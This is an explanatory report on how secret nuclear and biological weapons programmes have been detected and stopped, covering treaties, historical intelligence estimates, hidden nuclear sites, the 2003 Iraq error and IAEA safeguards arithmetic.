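# Finding and stopping secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes, and whether AI helps those who hide or those who search

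## What does it take to find and stop a secret weapons programme?

A secret weapons programme is an organised effort to acquire a weapon that a state or group has promised not to have, or wants nobody else to know about. The programmes that worry governments most are nuclear and biological. Nine states have nuclear weapons. No state admits to having biological ones today, although the US government's arms control report of April 2025 lists Russia and North Korea as running offensive programmes, according to Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*

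A proliferator is a state or group that seeks a nuclear or biological weapon in secret. A detector is anyone who tries to discover such an effort, whether an intelligence agency, an inspectorate, a customs service or an outside analyst with satellite photographs. Detectors look for signatures, which are the observable traces a programme leaves, such as a building, an emission, a purchase, a message or a person who talks.

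### What the treaties forbid

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone and from helping other states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

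Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. It also forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. Two other articles limit what these rules can achieve. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear energy, and nothing in the treaty bans enriching uranium or separating plutonium, so a state can lawfully come fairly close to a bomb under inspection. Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice.

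The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else do so. Whether holding an agent or toxin is legal depends on its purpose. Article I, as quoted by UNODA, covers any whose kind or amount has "no justification" for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, so a vaccine laboratory may legally hold a deadly microbe. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the five permanent members can veto the request.

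### What a programme has to do, and what shows

A nuclear weapons programme begins with a decision, which leaves almost no trace unless someone reveals it or intercepts a message about it. Some states that want the option of a bomb never build one in secret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) use the political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between hedging (developing the technology under cover of a civilian programme while putting off the weapon), hiding, and sprinting openly for a bomb. They add that states switch between these strategies as their fear of exposure rises or falls.

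Purchases can also reveal a secret nuclear programme. Few countries make everything such a programme needs, so orders for special materials and machinery cross borders and leave records with suppliers, shippers and banks. Many of these goods are dual-use, meaning they also have civilian uses, so a single order seldom proves that the buyer is building a weapon.

Then the programme has to make fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called this the greatest single obstacle for most countries and also the best opportunity for catching them. Making plutonium is harder to hide than enriching uranium with modern equipment, because it takes a reactor. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off some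 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, according to the US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). Infrared sensors on satellites can detect that heat. Uranium enrichment once needed enormous plants that used huge amounts of electricity, but a modern plant of gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier, is closer in size and power use to a large commercial building.

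Building the weapon itself is the hardest stage to detect because, as Allison and Herzog point out, the work fits into small laboratories or scattered sites. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. A test explosion is easy to detect, but by then the programme has succeeded.

Biological programmes run through research, production, weaponisation (turning an agent into something that a weapon can deliver) and testing. They have no bottleneck comparable to fissile material, and their early stages look like ordinary science. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, no signature clearly separates research on an offensive agent from research on a vaccine against it, and almost all the production equipment also has civilian uses. Weaponisation and field tests are easier to detect than the earlier stages, which is nearly the reverse of the nuclear case, but legitimate activities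 can leave some of the same traces.

Small programmes are also harder to find than large ones. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and most of those programmes had fewer than 100 staff. The Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, was an exception. Dedicated units, training exercises and written doctrine can reveal a large military programme, but a team of a few dozen people inside a security service has none of these.

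### The layers of detection and prevention

Human intelligence is information from people such as agents, defectors, travellers and employees with moral objections. Signals intelligence is intercepted communications. Human sources matter more in larger programmes, because every employee could leak. According to the National Academies, South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs with a workforce of about 1,000 over the life of the project and never more than 300 at a time. They judge that even an experienced nuclear state would need several hundred people for a wholly secret programme.

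Satellites photograph buildings, roads, excavations and steam, and some carry heat sensors. They are good at finding large, distinctive plants but less good at showing what happens inside them. Two years before China's first bomb test, American analysts identified the enrichment plant at Lanzhou that would supply the uranium for it, but they thought the plant would not be working for another three years, according to the National Academies.

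IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to check a state's declared stocks against its records, install seals and cameras, and take samples. They have been weakest at finding undeclared facilities, which a state was obliged to report but did not. After Iraq's hidden programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the states that accept it, but no comparable inspection system exists for biology.

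Export controls require a company to obtain a licence before it sells listed or suspect goods, software or knowledge abroad. They deny proliferators some supplies and make others slower and more expensive to get. They also help detect programmes, since an odd order can be the earliest sign that one exists.

Interdiction means directly stopping a programme or its supplies by denying exports, seizing cargo, breaking up smuggling networks, carrying out sabotage or, in extreme cases, bombing. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Interdiction depends on the other layers to identify which shipment to seize or which building to bomb.

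### Suspecting, locating, proving and stopping

Detecting a programme is best treated as four separate achievements, because searchers can manage one and fail at the next.

Suspicion is the easiest part, and it is often wrong. Cross and Carus write that during the Second World War the Allies believed Germany had more advanced biological weapons than it did, while Western authorities seem to have had no idea how large Japan's programme was.

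Locating a programme means identifying its sites, which can take years after suspicion first arises. According to the National Academies' chronology, evidence of a secret Iranian enrichment programme began to emerge publicly in 1995, but an Iranian opposition group did not reveal the site at Natanz until August 2002. Western governments had worried about Iraq's nuclear programme since the late 1970s but missed a large part of it until after the 1991 Gulf War.

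Evidence of a secret programme has to convince people who would rather not act. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes allies who had come to doubt American evidence of treaty violations, some of whom also found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. When the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998, it failed to persuade critics that the plant had anything to do with weapons. Violations of the nuclear treaty are easier to prove than violations of the biological one. An enrichment plant that a non-nuclear-weapon state hides from inspectors is close to proof in itself, whereas whether a hidden fermenter violates the BWC depends on what its owner means to do with it.

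Finding a secret weapons programme does not necessarily stop it. Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from cheating than the consequences will take away. North Korea's programme supports his argument. It built nuclear weapons even though US satellites spotted its reactor early in construction in the 1980s and inspectors confirmed in 1992 and 1993 that it had separated plutonium. Military force may not stop a programme either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, but the Iraqi programme grew through the rest of the decade. Libya, by contrast, gave up its programme at the start of 2004 under American and British pressure, before it had made any fissile material.

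### Why nobody knows the detection rate

The detection rate is the share of secret programmes that detectors find within a stated time. It is hard to measure because the total has to include the programmes that nobody found.

Even the best lists of secret weapons programmes include only known cases. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, of which 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The National Academies write that US intelligence noticed foreign nuclear efforts relatively early "in every known case", which leaves out any programme that was never discovered. If analysts have a list of 20 secret programmes and 18 were found in time, the detection rate appears to be 90 per cent. Five more programmes that never came to light would lower it to 72 per cent, and no study of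 the original 20 could show this.

The number of undiscovered programmes is probably modest for nuclear weapons, since a programme that gets as far as making fissile material is hard to hide for decades, but it could be large for biological weapons. Cross and Carus observe that most of what the public knows about covert biological attacks comes from disclosures made years afterwards. They also mention repeated reports that Taiwan had, or may have had, a biological programme in the 1970s and 1980s. These reports give no details, so an analyst cannot say whether to include Taiwan in the total number of programmes.

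The delay in finding a programme also depends on what counts as finding it. Iran's delay is seven years longer if the programme was found in 2002, when an opposition group identified the Natanz site, than if it was found in 1995, when public evidence emerged.

### The chance of being found over time

Although the true rate is out of reach, simple arithmetic shows how it would behave. Let p be the chance that detectors find a given programme in any one year. The chance that they miss it that year is 1 − p. If each year is independent of the others, the chance that they miss it n years running is (1 − p)^n, and so the chance that they find it at least once is

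1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a secret programme has a chance p = 0.2 of being discovered each year, independent of other years, and runs for n = 10 years. The chance that it stays hidden throughout is 0.8^10, or about 0.107, so the chance of discovery is about 89 per cent. The chance of discovery grows the longer the programme runs, from about 49 per cent after three years to 59 per cent after four.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured p, and the IAEA's detection goals can't be used in its place because they concern the diversion of nuclear material.

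The assumption that the chance of detection is independent from year to year is more doubtful than the figure of 0.2. If detectors missed a programme last year because they have no source in the country, they will probably miss it this year for the same reason. Suppose that half of all programmes face a yearly detection chance of 0.4 and the other half, which are well hidden, face none. The average is still 0.2, but over ten years detectors find only about 50 per cent of the programmes instead of 89 per cent. A high cumulative detection rate therefore depends on every programme facing a real risk of detection each year, as well as on the average.

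The yearly chance of discovery, p, also changes as a programme moves through its stages. A hypothetical nuclear programme might spend three years on planning and purchasing at p = 0.05, four years building and running a fissile-material plant at 0.3, and three years assembling weapons at 0.05. Multiplying the yearly chances of a miss gives an 18 per cent chance of escaping discovery over the decade, and so an 82 per cent chance of being found. The four plant years alone would give a 76 per cent chance of discovery. A biological programme with no stage that is easier to detect, at 0.05 throughout, would face a 40 per cent chance over the same ten years.

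The number of secret programmes that succeed also depends on how many states try. If ten proliferators each face the 89 per cent risk of being caught, on average about one of them still gets through. Allison and Herzog's model of nuclear proliferation has separate terms for how often states try and how likely detectors are to catch them. They start by assuming 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years. They treat attempts as independent events, but acknowledge that real decisions to seek a bomb are not.

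Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on its effect on three quantities. It could change p, the chance of detection in a given year, by improving the search or the concealment. It could reduce n, the number of years a programme takes, which would leave detectors less time to catch it. It could also change the number of attempts, by making a weapon look easier to get or exposure look less likely. These effects can offset one another. If better analysis raised p from 0.2 to 0.3 while faster work cut a ten-year programme to six, the chance of discovery would barely change, going from 89 to 88 per cent. If the number of attempts also doubled, about twice as many programmes would escape, despite the better analysis.

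## How often have secret programmes been found, and how early?

Scholars have compared declassified intelligence estimates with what later became known and found them mostly accurate. Historians can also date the discovery of a few hidden plants, most of which were found late. Much of the argument over how well intelligence agencies perform comes from confusing these two kinds of evidence.

### Grading the old estimates

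A single estimate is hard to grade. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives the example of a general who estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and then loses it, which could be due to bad judgement or bad luck. Researchers usually address this problem by grading many estimates together, and three projects have done so for nuclear programmes.

Alex Bollfrass, a political scientist, compared how US, British, West German and East German intelligence tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Bollfrass's article for Good Authority reports that US and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European services got half of theirs wrong. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. American intelligence had earlier underestimated the Soviet programme, which produced its first bomb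 in 1949, in half the time predicted, according to Houghton. Bollfrass's *The Half-Lives of Others* links many of the errors to traits of the programmes themselves. Programmes were hardest to assess when they lacked international safeguards, had advanced infrastructure or imported key technology. The difficulty with imports is surprising, because foreign orders ought to leave a trail.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, looked only at US assessments of other countries' intentions. The study graded 199 assessments, from 1957 to 1966, of whether particular countries wanted nuclear weapons. An assessment counted as correct if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened within the stated period, or if it gave worse than even odds and the event did not happen. Miller left out another 54 assessments because words like "could" or "might" made them impossible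 to prove wrong. Close to 80 per cent of the 199 were correct, but accuracy varied by year. It rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960, and was above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963. An estimate from 1974, graded in the same way, scored 89 per cent.

Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* separates predictions that a country would seek nuclear weapons from predictions that it would not. Its percentages imply the following counts.

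| US assessments | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proliferation, rightly | 14 | 43 |
| Predicted proliferation, wrongly | 18 | 8 |
| Predicted restraint, rightly | 7 | 92 |
| Predicted restraint, wrongly | 4 | 13 |
| Share correct | 49% | 87% |

The improvement came almost entirely from fewer false positives. Analysts recognised actual proliferators at about the same rate in both periods, in 14 of 18 assessments (78 per cent) in the first and 43 of 56 (77 per cent) in the second. But they wrongly suspected fewer countries. In the 1950s those had included Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany, each wrongly suspected at least twice. In 1957–58 an analyst who predicted restraint for every country would have been right 58 per cent of the time, more often than the professional analysts were. By the 1960s the same rule would have been right 64 per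 cent of the time, but the professionals did much better.

Miller attributes the improvement in the estimates to learning from early failures, after finding that other explanations fit poorly. America's first spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they photographed China, India and Israel, not the European allies and Japan, for which the estimates improved. The membership of the board that supervised the estimates barely changed between 1958 and 1960. The partial test ban treaty came in 1963, three years too late to explain the improvement. Miller's argument relies on ruling out these alternatives, with support from a close reading of the Swedish, West German and Japanese estimates. It is plausible but not conclusive.

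The third project seems to contradict the other two. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study by the political scientists Montgomery and Mount, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. *Weapons grade*, Koch's 2010 profile of Montgomery, puts the number of overestimates at nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery's main explanation is that existing policy biases the analysis, so that warnings grow more ominous as relations with a country worsen.

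Much of the disagreement comes from what each project counted. Montgomery and Mount counted only countries thought to have tried for a bomb, which left out the easy cases where analysts correctly said that a country had no programme. They also asked how far along a programme was, which is harder to judge than whether it existed. Bollfrass and Miller counted estimates, so an intelligence service that says every year that Norway is not building a bomb adds a correct estimate each year. The results also vary by period. In Miller's figures, false positives outnumber missed proliferators by 18 to 4 in the 1950s, but misses outnumber false positives by 13 to 8 in the 1960s. The 1960s figures point in the same direction as Bollfrass's finding, although the ratio is far below ten to one.

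### Right about the country, wrong about the plant

An intelligence estimate of Argentina's nuclear programme was accurate even though analysts had missed the programme's most important building. Argentina was one of two cases that *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) examined in detail. The study graded only finished assessments that a government body had produced collectively for senior decision-makers, which excluded most day-to-day reporting.

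Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the entire project. In May 1979 British intelligence reported that it had no evidence that the Argentine government meant to start a weapons programme. Bollfrass calls this a fair conclusion, since Argentina probably never intended to build a bomb. But British intelligence did not know that the plant existed, which would have been a grave failure if Argentina had wanted a bomb. American assessments did not mention the plant either before Argentina's president announced it in November 1983, though the CIA claimed two years later that it had known since 1981. According to a former Argentine official, a US embassy attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, but was given a staged visit and learned nothing from it.

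In the other case, India, a few months' difference in timing would have changed the forecast's grade. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct but of little use to anyone who relied on it. American intelligence gave no warning of the test either. Its post-mortem found that analysts had paid little attention to the few reports that pointed to India's intentions, and that collectors had generally assumed someone else was responsible for getting hard evidence.

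Miller's sample includes 11 assessments of Israel, and American analysts were right in nine of them, even though the United States had missed Israel's reactor for two years or more. The sample contains no assessments of Iraq, Iran, Syria or North Korea. A score of 80 or 90 per cent therefore measures how well analysts judged countries they were already watching, and can't be used for p, the yearly chance of discovery.

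### Five hidden nuclear projects

The table below covers five projects that states hid from other governments or from inspectors. Each start date is the earliest at which the state is known to have committed to the project or, in Syria's case, to have opened talks with its supplier. Several of these dates are approximate.

| Project | Start | First suspicion | Public exposure | Source of the tip | Years from start to exposure |
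|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: reactor at Dimona | About 1955 | Mid-1960 | December 1960 | An American company official | 5 |
| Iraq: uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1970s, about the wider nuclear programme | Mid-1991 | A defector, then inspectors after a lost war | 9 |
| Iran: enrichment plant at Natanz | 1985 | By 1995, without a site | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | 17 |
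| Syria: reactor at al-Kibar | 1997 | Mid-2000s | April 2008, after its bombing in 2007 | Israeli intelligence | 11 |
| North Korea: uranium enrichment | Late 1990s | By 2002 | November 2010 | North Korea, which showed it to a visitor | About 12 |

The Eisenhower administration discovered Israel's nuclear project more than five years after it began and at least two years after construction started at Dimona, according to the historians Avner Cohen and William Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. Cohen and Burr (2015) established from a declassified document that the first report came from an American corporate official who talked to US diplomats in Tel Aviv in the summer of 1960. An Israeli Treasury official had meanwhile told American visitors that the site was a textile plant, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *U.S. Reveals It Has Known About Israel’s Nuclear Program*.

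Dimona's purpose remained in doubt after the site was found. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a US report from December 1960 that correctly called the project weapons-related and said it would include a plant for extracting plutonium. From then until the late 1960s, every known US estimate treated the plutonium plant as an open question. West German intelligence did worse. According to the Wilson Center, it was still telling ministers in 1985 that it had no proof of operational Israeli weapons. The delay mattered because, as the National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues, US pressure on France and Israel soon after the project began might have ended it.

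Iraq's case is the most embarrassing for inspectors. After the Osiraq bombing, Iraq began trying to enrich uranium in secret. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear centre, and correctly found the declared material in order. American air planners began the 1991 war with two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors uncovered more than twenty, with the help of a defector's account and access guaranteed by the ceasefire terms. Iraq had put most of its effort into an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and few analysts had been looking for it. Iraq had long been a suspect, so the failure was in locating the programme and judging its size.

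American officials dated Syria's first discussions with North Korea about a reactor to as early as 1997, VOA reported. Construction began around 2001. Israel obtained the decisive evidence, told Washington, and bombed the building on 6 September 2007. The United States said nothing publicly until April 2008, when the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) described a covert reactor capable of producing plutonium. The CIA showed members of Congress photographs from inside the building, while Syria insisted it was an ordinary military site, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. American intelligence still had only "low confidence" that the site was part of a weapons programme, according to the *Washington Post*, as cited in Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008).

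The United States accused North Korea in 2002 of enriching uranium in secret. In 2010 Montgomery considered that accusation dubious, and Koch presents it as a leading example of policy distorting analysis. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting Stanford professor a modern enrichment plant that American intelligence had not detected. The plant doesn't prove that the 2002 accusation was right about how far the work had got at the time, but it casts doubt on one scorecard's listing of the case as an American exaggeration.

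All five discoveries came through people: a talkative businessman, a defector, exiles, a foreign spy service and the proliferator itself. Satellites and analysts helped a good deal, and Western agencies may have located Natanz before the opposition group named it, but as far as the public record shows, routine monitoring discovered none of these sites.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014) that solutions for finding small programmes and undeclared facilities are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". The task force wanted the government to look for proliferators much earlier, using commercial, financial and personal data as well as public sources, instead of mainly checking whether states kept to particular treaties. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study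 finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*, a reprint of a *New York Times* article, quotes Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, on past programmes: "we found these at the last moment, if we found them at all." Partly because of the board's findings, Congress repeatedly asked for a detailed monitoring plan, and then commissioned the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021).

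The board judged tools and organisation but did not count how often they had worked. Bollfrass would put more weight on long-range warning. American analysts failed to predict particular North Korean tests, but decades earlier they had correctly warned roughly when North Korea would be able to threaten the US mainland. Policymakers still couldn't stop the programme despite that warning.

### Iraq in 2003

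The 2003 judgement on Iraq was by far the most damaging error in the record, and Bollfrass treats it as a major exception to the usual pattern of underestimates.

The error began with the discovery in 1991 that American analysts had missed most of Iraq's enrichment work, which left them determined not to miss it again. Over the next few years IAEA inspectors dismantled what was left of the programme, and by 1998 they could find no sign that Iraq still had the means to make weapons material. That December the inspectors left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes, and first-hand information stopped. From then on, the United States relied on defectors, intercepted purchases and its knowledge of Saddam Hussein's past deceptions.

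In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked. Much of the evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and were later proved right. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the finding that Iraq had restarted its programme. The estimate included these dissents, but senior officials still cited the tubes in public as evidence of a bomb programme.

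Other evidence was worse. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. On biological weapons, analysts relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up a story about mobile laboratories. German intelligence was handling him, and American intelligence officers had never properly questioned him.

The inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that the Niger documents were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search of Iraq after the war, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart the programme after 1991. In 2005 a presidential commission said that the agencies had been "dead wrong"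 in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

Explanations for the US intelligence failure on Iraq differ. The journalist Gareth Porter blames a policy climate in which the existence of Iraqi weapons programmes was taken for granted, and Montgomery's research supports a similar view. The presidential commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it accepted that the atmosphere had not encouraged doubt. Iraq's own conduct also contributed. In *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, Bollfrass notes that Iraq was deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran, and quotes another scholar's verdict that US intelligence could not or would not grasp that the inspections had worked.

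These explanations are compatible, and the same mistake in reasoning underlies all of them. Iraq had hidden a programme before, so analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was hiding one again. As a result, an inspector's failure to find something could almost never have counted in Iraq's favour.

The war killed nearly 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis, and American accusations against other countries became easier to dismiss. An accuracy score leaves out these consequences and gives the 2002 estimate no more weight than a wrong guess about Belgium in the 1950s.

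### Biological programmes

Nobody has graded biological estimates as Miller graded nuclear ones. The closest work is Carus's *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017), which started from experts' lists of suspected programmes and went back to the sources behind them. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, gives the results. Of 44 countries suspected since 1915, 23 had, probably had or possibly had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one.

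Suspicions of a biological programme have been right about half the time, and about 41 per cent of the suspects were probably innocent. In Miller's sample for 1960–66, only 8 of 51 accusations, or 16 per cent, were wrong. The comparison is rough, because Carus's suspects come from a century of public claims of varying quality, while Miller graded formal estimates. Still, a higher error rate is to be expected for biological programmes, because ordinary laboratories look so much like weapons laboratories.

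Carus's count measures how often suspicion was justified, but it can't show how often real programmes escaped suspicion at the time. The best testimony on that comes from Cross, who was the deputy US national intelligence officer responsible for biological weapons analysis. *Biological Weapons in the ‘Shadow War’* (Cross, 2021) calls the record of most intelligence agencies on biological programmes "dismal". It lists five programmes that Western agencies failed to identify and characterise correctly: the huge Soviet one, Iraq's medium-sized one before the 1991 war, and smaller ones in Rhodesia, South Africa and Chile.

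Cross lists only failures, so the list can't show how often agencies fail, and in some of these cases they suspected something but misjudged what it was. But the five programmes make up more than a fifth of the 23 that Carus counts, and they include the largest ever. The number of active programmes peaked in 1990, at possibly as many as eight, fifteen years after the treaty banning them came into force. At least three of Cross's five, the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes, were running that year.

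### The programmes nobody found

Leaving out the programmes that nobody found creates survivorship bias, which affects everything in this record, though not all of it equally.

The accuracy scores are probably a little too high, because a prediction of restraint is counted as correct if the country has a secret programme that never comes to light. If five of the 92 correct predictions of restraint in Miller's 1960–66 sample were actually wrong for this reason, overall accuracy would fall only from 87 to 83 per cent, but the share of assessments of actual proliferators that analysts got right would fall from 77 to 70 per cent.

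These delays probably understate the true ones, because they leave out any project that is still secret. The five nuclear projects took a median of 11 years from start to public exposure. At that pace, few programmes begun in the past ten years would appear on any list yet, even if detection were as good as it has ever been, so a short list of recent cases is weak evidence that few states are trying.

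Countries whose secrets came out for reasons that had little to do with detection, such as a lost war or a change of government, offer a partial check on how much detection misses. For nuclear weapons the results are fairly reassuring. Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed far more than anyone had expected, but Iraq was already a suspect. Argentina's plant was a surprise, but analysts had been interested in the country for years because it refused to join the nuclear treaty. Work that nobody suspected has tended to be small. South Korea, for example, admitted in 2004 that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000 without telling inspectors. All ten states that Bleek counts as having acquired deliverable weapons were suspected abroad before they finished. Undiscovered nuclear efforts are therefore most likely to be small or to have stopped early.

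The same check shows a worse record for biological programmes. Outsiders missed or badly misjudged the Rhodesian, South African and Chilean programmes, and much of what they now know about them emerged only after the governments that ran them had lost power. Governments that have stayed in power and kept their archives shut, such as North Korea's, have never been checked this way.

Survivorship bias also affects any estimate of p from these cases. Dimona was exposed roughly two years after construction began, Natanz after two and North Korea's plant after less than two, while Israel took about six to identify the reactor in Syria. The average is about three years, which would imply a yearly chance of discovery of about one in three once a state starts building a plant. That is close to the 0.3 assumed earlier for the plant years of a hypothetical programme, but it is better read as an upper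 limit, because the calculation includes only plants that came to light, and North Korea chose to reveal its own.

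## How do inspectors and sensors find secret nuclear work?

IAEA inspectors spend most of their time checking nuclear material that states have declared. Searching for concealed plants is a newer task, and the tools for it are weaker. Inspectors can find no problems with declared material and still miss secret work, as happened in Iraq before 1991.

### Checking what a state has declared

Safeguards start with a declaration. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of every plant that handles it. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the state must also report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. This rule dates from 1992 and replaced one that let a state wait until about six months before it brought nuclear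 material into the plant. Iran was still following the older rule when the Natanz site came to light in 2002.

The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. At each stocktaking the operator works out how much material ought to be there and compares it with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Inspectors can count fuel assemblies one by one, so the total should match the plant's records exactly. Powders, liquids and gases have to be measured, and because no measurement is exact, a plant that handles them nearly always shows some discrepancy.

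The IAEA has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. Suppose the uncertainty in a plant's accounts, expressed as a standard deviation, is 2 kg of plutonium, and the agency sets the alarm at three standard deviations, or 6 kg. If 8 kg went missing and the errors followed a bell curve, the alarm would go off about 84 per cent of the time. At a bigger plant with an uncertainty of 4 kg, the same rule would put the alarm at 12 kg and detect the same loss only about 16 per cent of the time. Lowering the alarm to two standard deviations would raise that to 50 per cent, but it would also cause more false alarms.

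Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material when no inspector is present. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and electronic seals also record when. Cameras watch places such as the ponds where reactors store spent fuel, and radiation detectors count fuel bundles as they leave certain reactors. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing odd, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. If a seal is broken, they measure the contents again, because a broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took anything.

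During an inspection, inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and measure items, and send samples to a laboratory. They also compare the building with the design that the state submitted, according to a safeguards tutorial by NTI, an American non-profit organisation. A plant can account for all its declared material and still break the rules, for example if its operator puts undeclared uranium into a reactor to make plutonium.

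### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors judge what size of loss matters using the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Both figures allow for material lost in manufacture. Some independent physicists have argued for decades that the figures are too high for a state with skilled weapons designers.

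The time available for detection depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts. The IAEA estimates this conversion time by assuming the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The agency's traditional timeliness goals set how quickly inspectors should detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
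|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For nuclear material already in metal form, the IAEA's target time for detecting a loss is longer than the time needed to turn the metal into weapon parts. A state that had prepared everything else could finish the parts before a monthly check revealed the loss. The IAEA can also lengthen its target times for states in which it has found no sign of undeclared work.

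### How many items to check

A store may hold hundreds of containers, and inspectors seldom have time to measure them all, so they take a random sample. Suppose the store holds N items, the state has falsified D of them, and the inspectors check n. Each falsified item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all D of them do is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. The IAEA decides what chance of missing them all it will accept, b, and solves for the sample size:

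n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

A state with 200 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, would have to empty ten of them to collect 8 kg, so D = 10. If the agency accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing all ten, then b = 0.1 and n comes to 41.1, which the IAEA rounds up to 42. The sample grows quickly when each container holds more. If each held 4 kg, two would be enough for a significant quantity, and inspectors would have to check 137.

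The formula is an approximation that inspectors could work out on a pocket calculator, and it gives a slightly larger sample than necessary. An exact calculation for the first example gives 41 containers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, found the same small excess when they applied both methods to past inspection data from a fuel fabrication plant.

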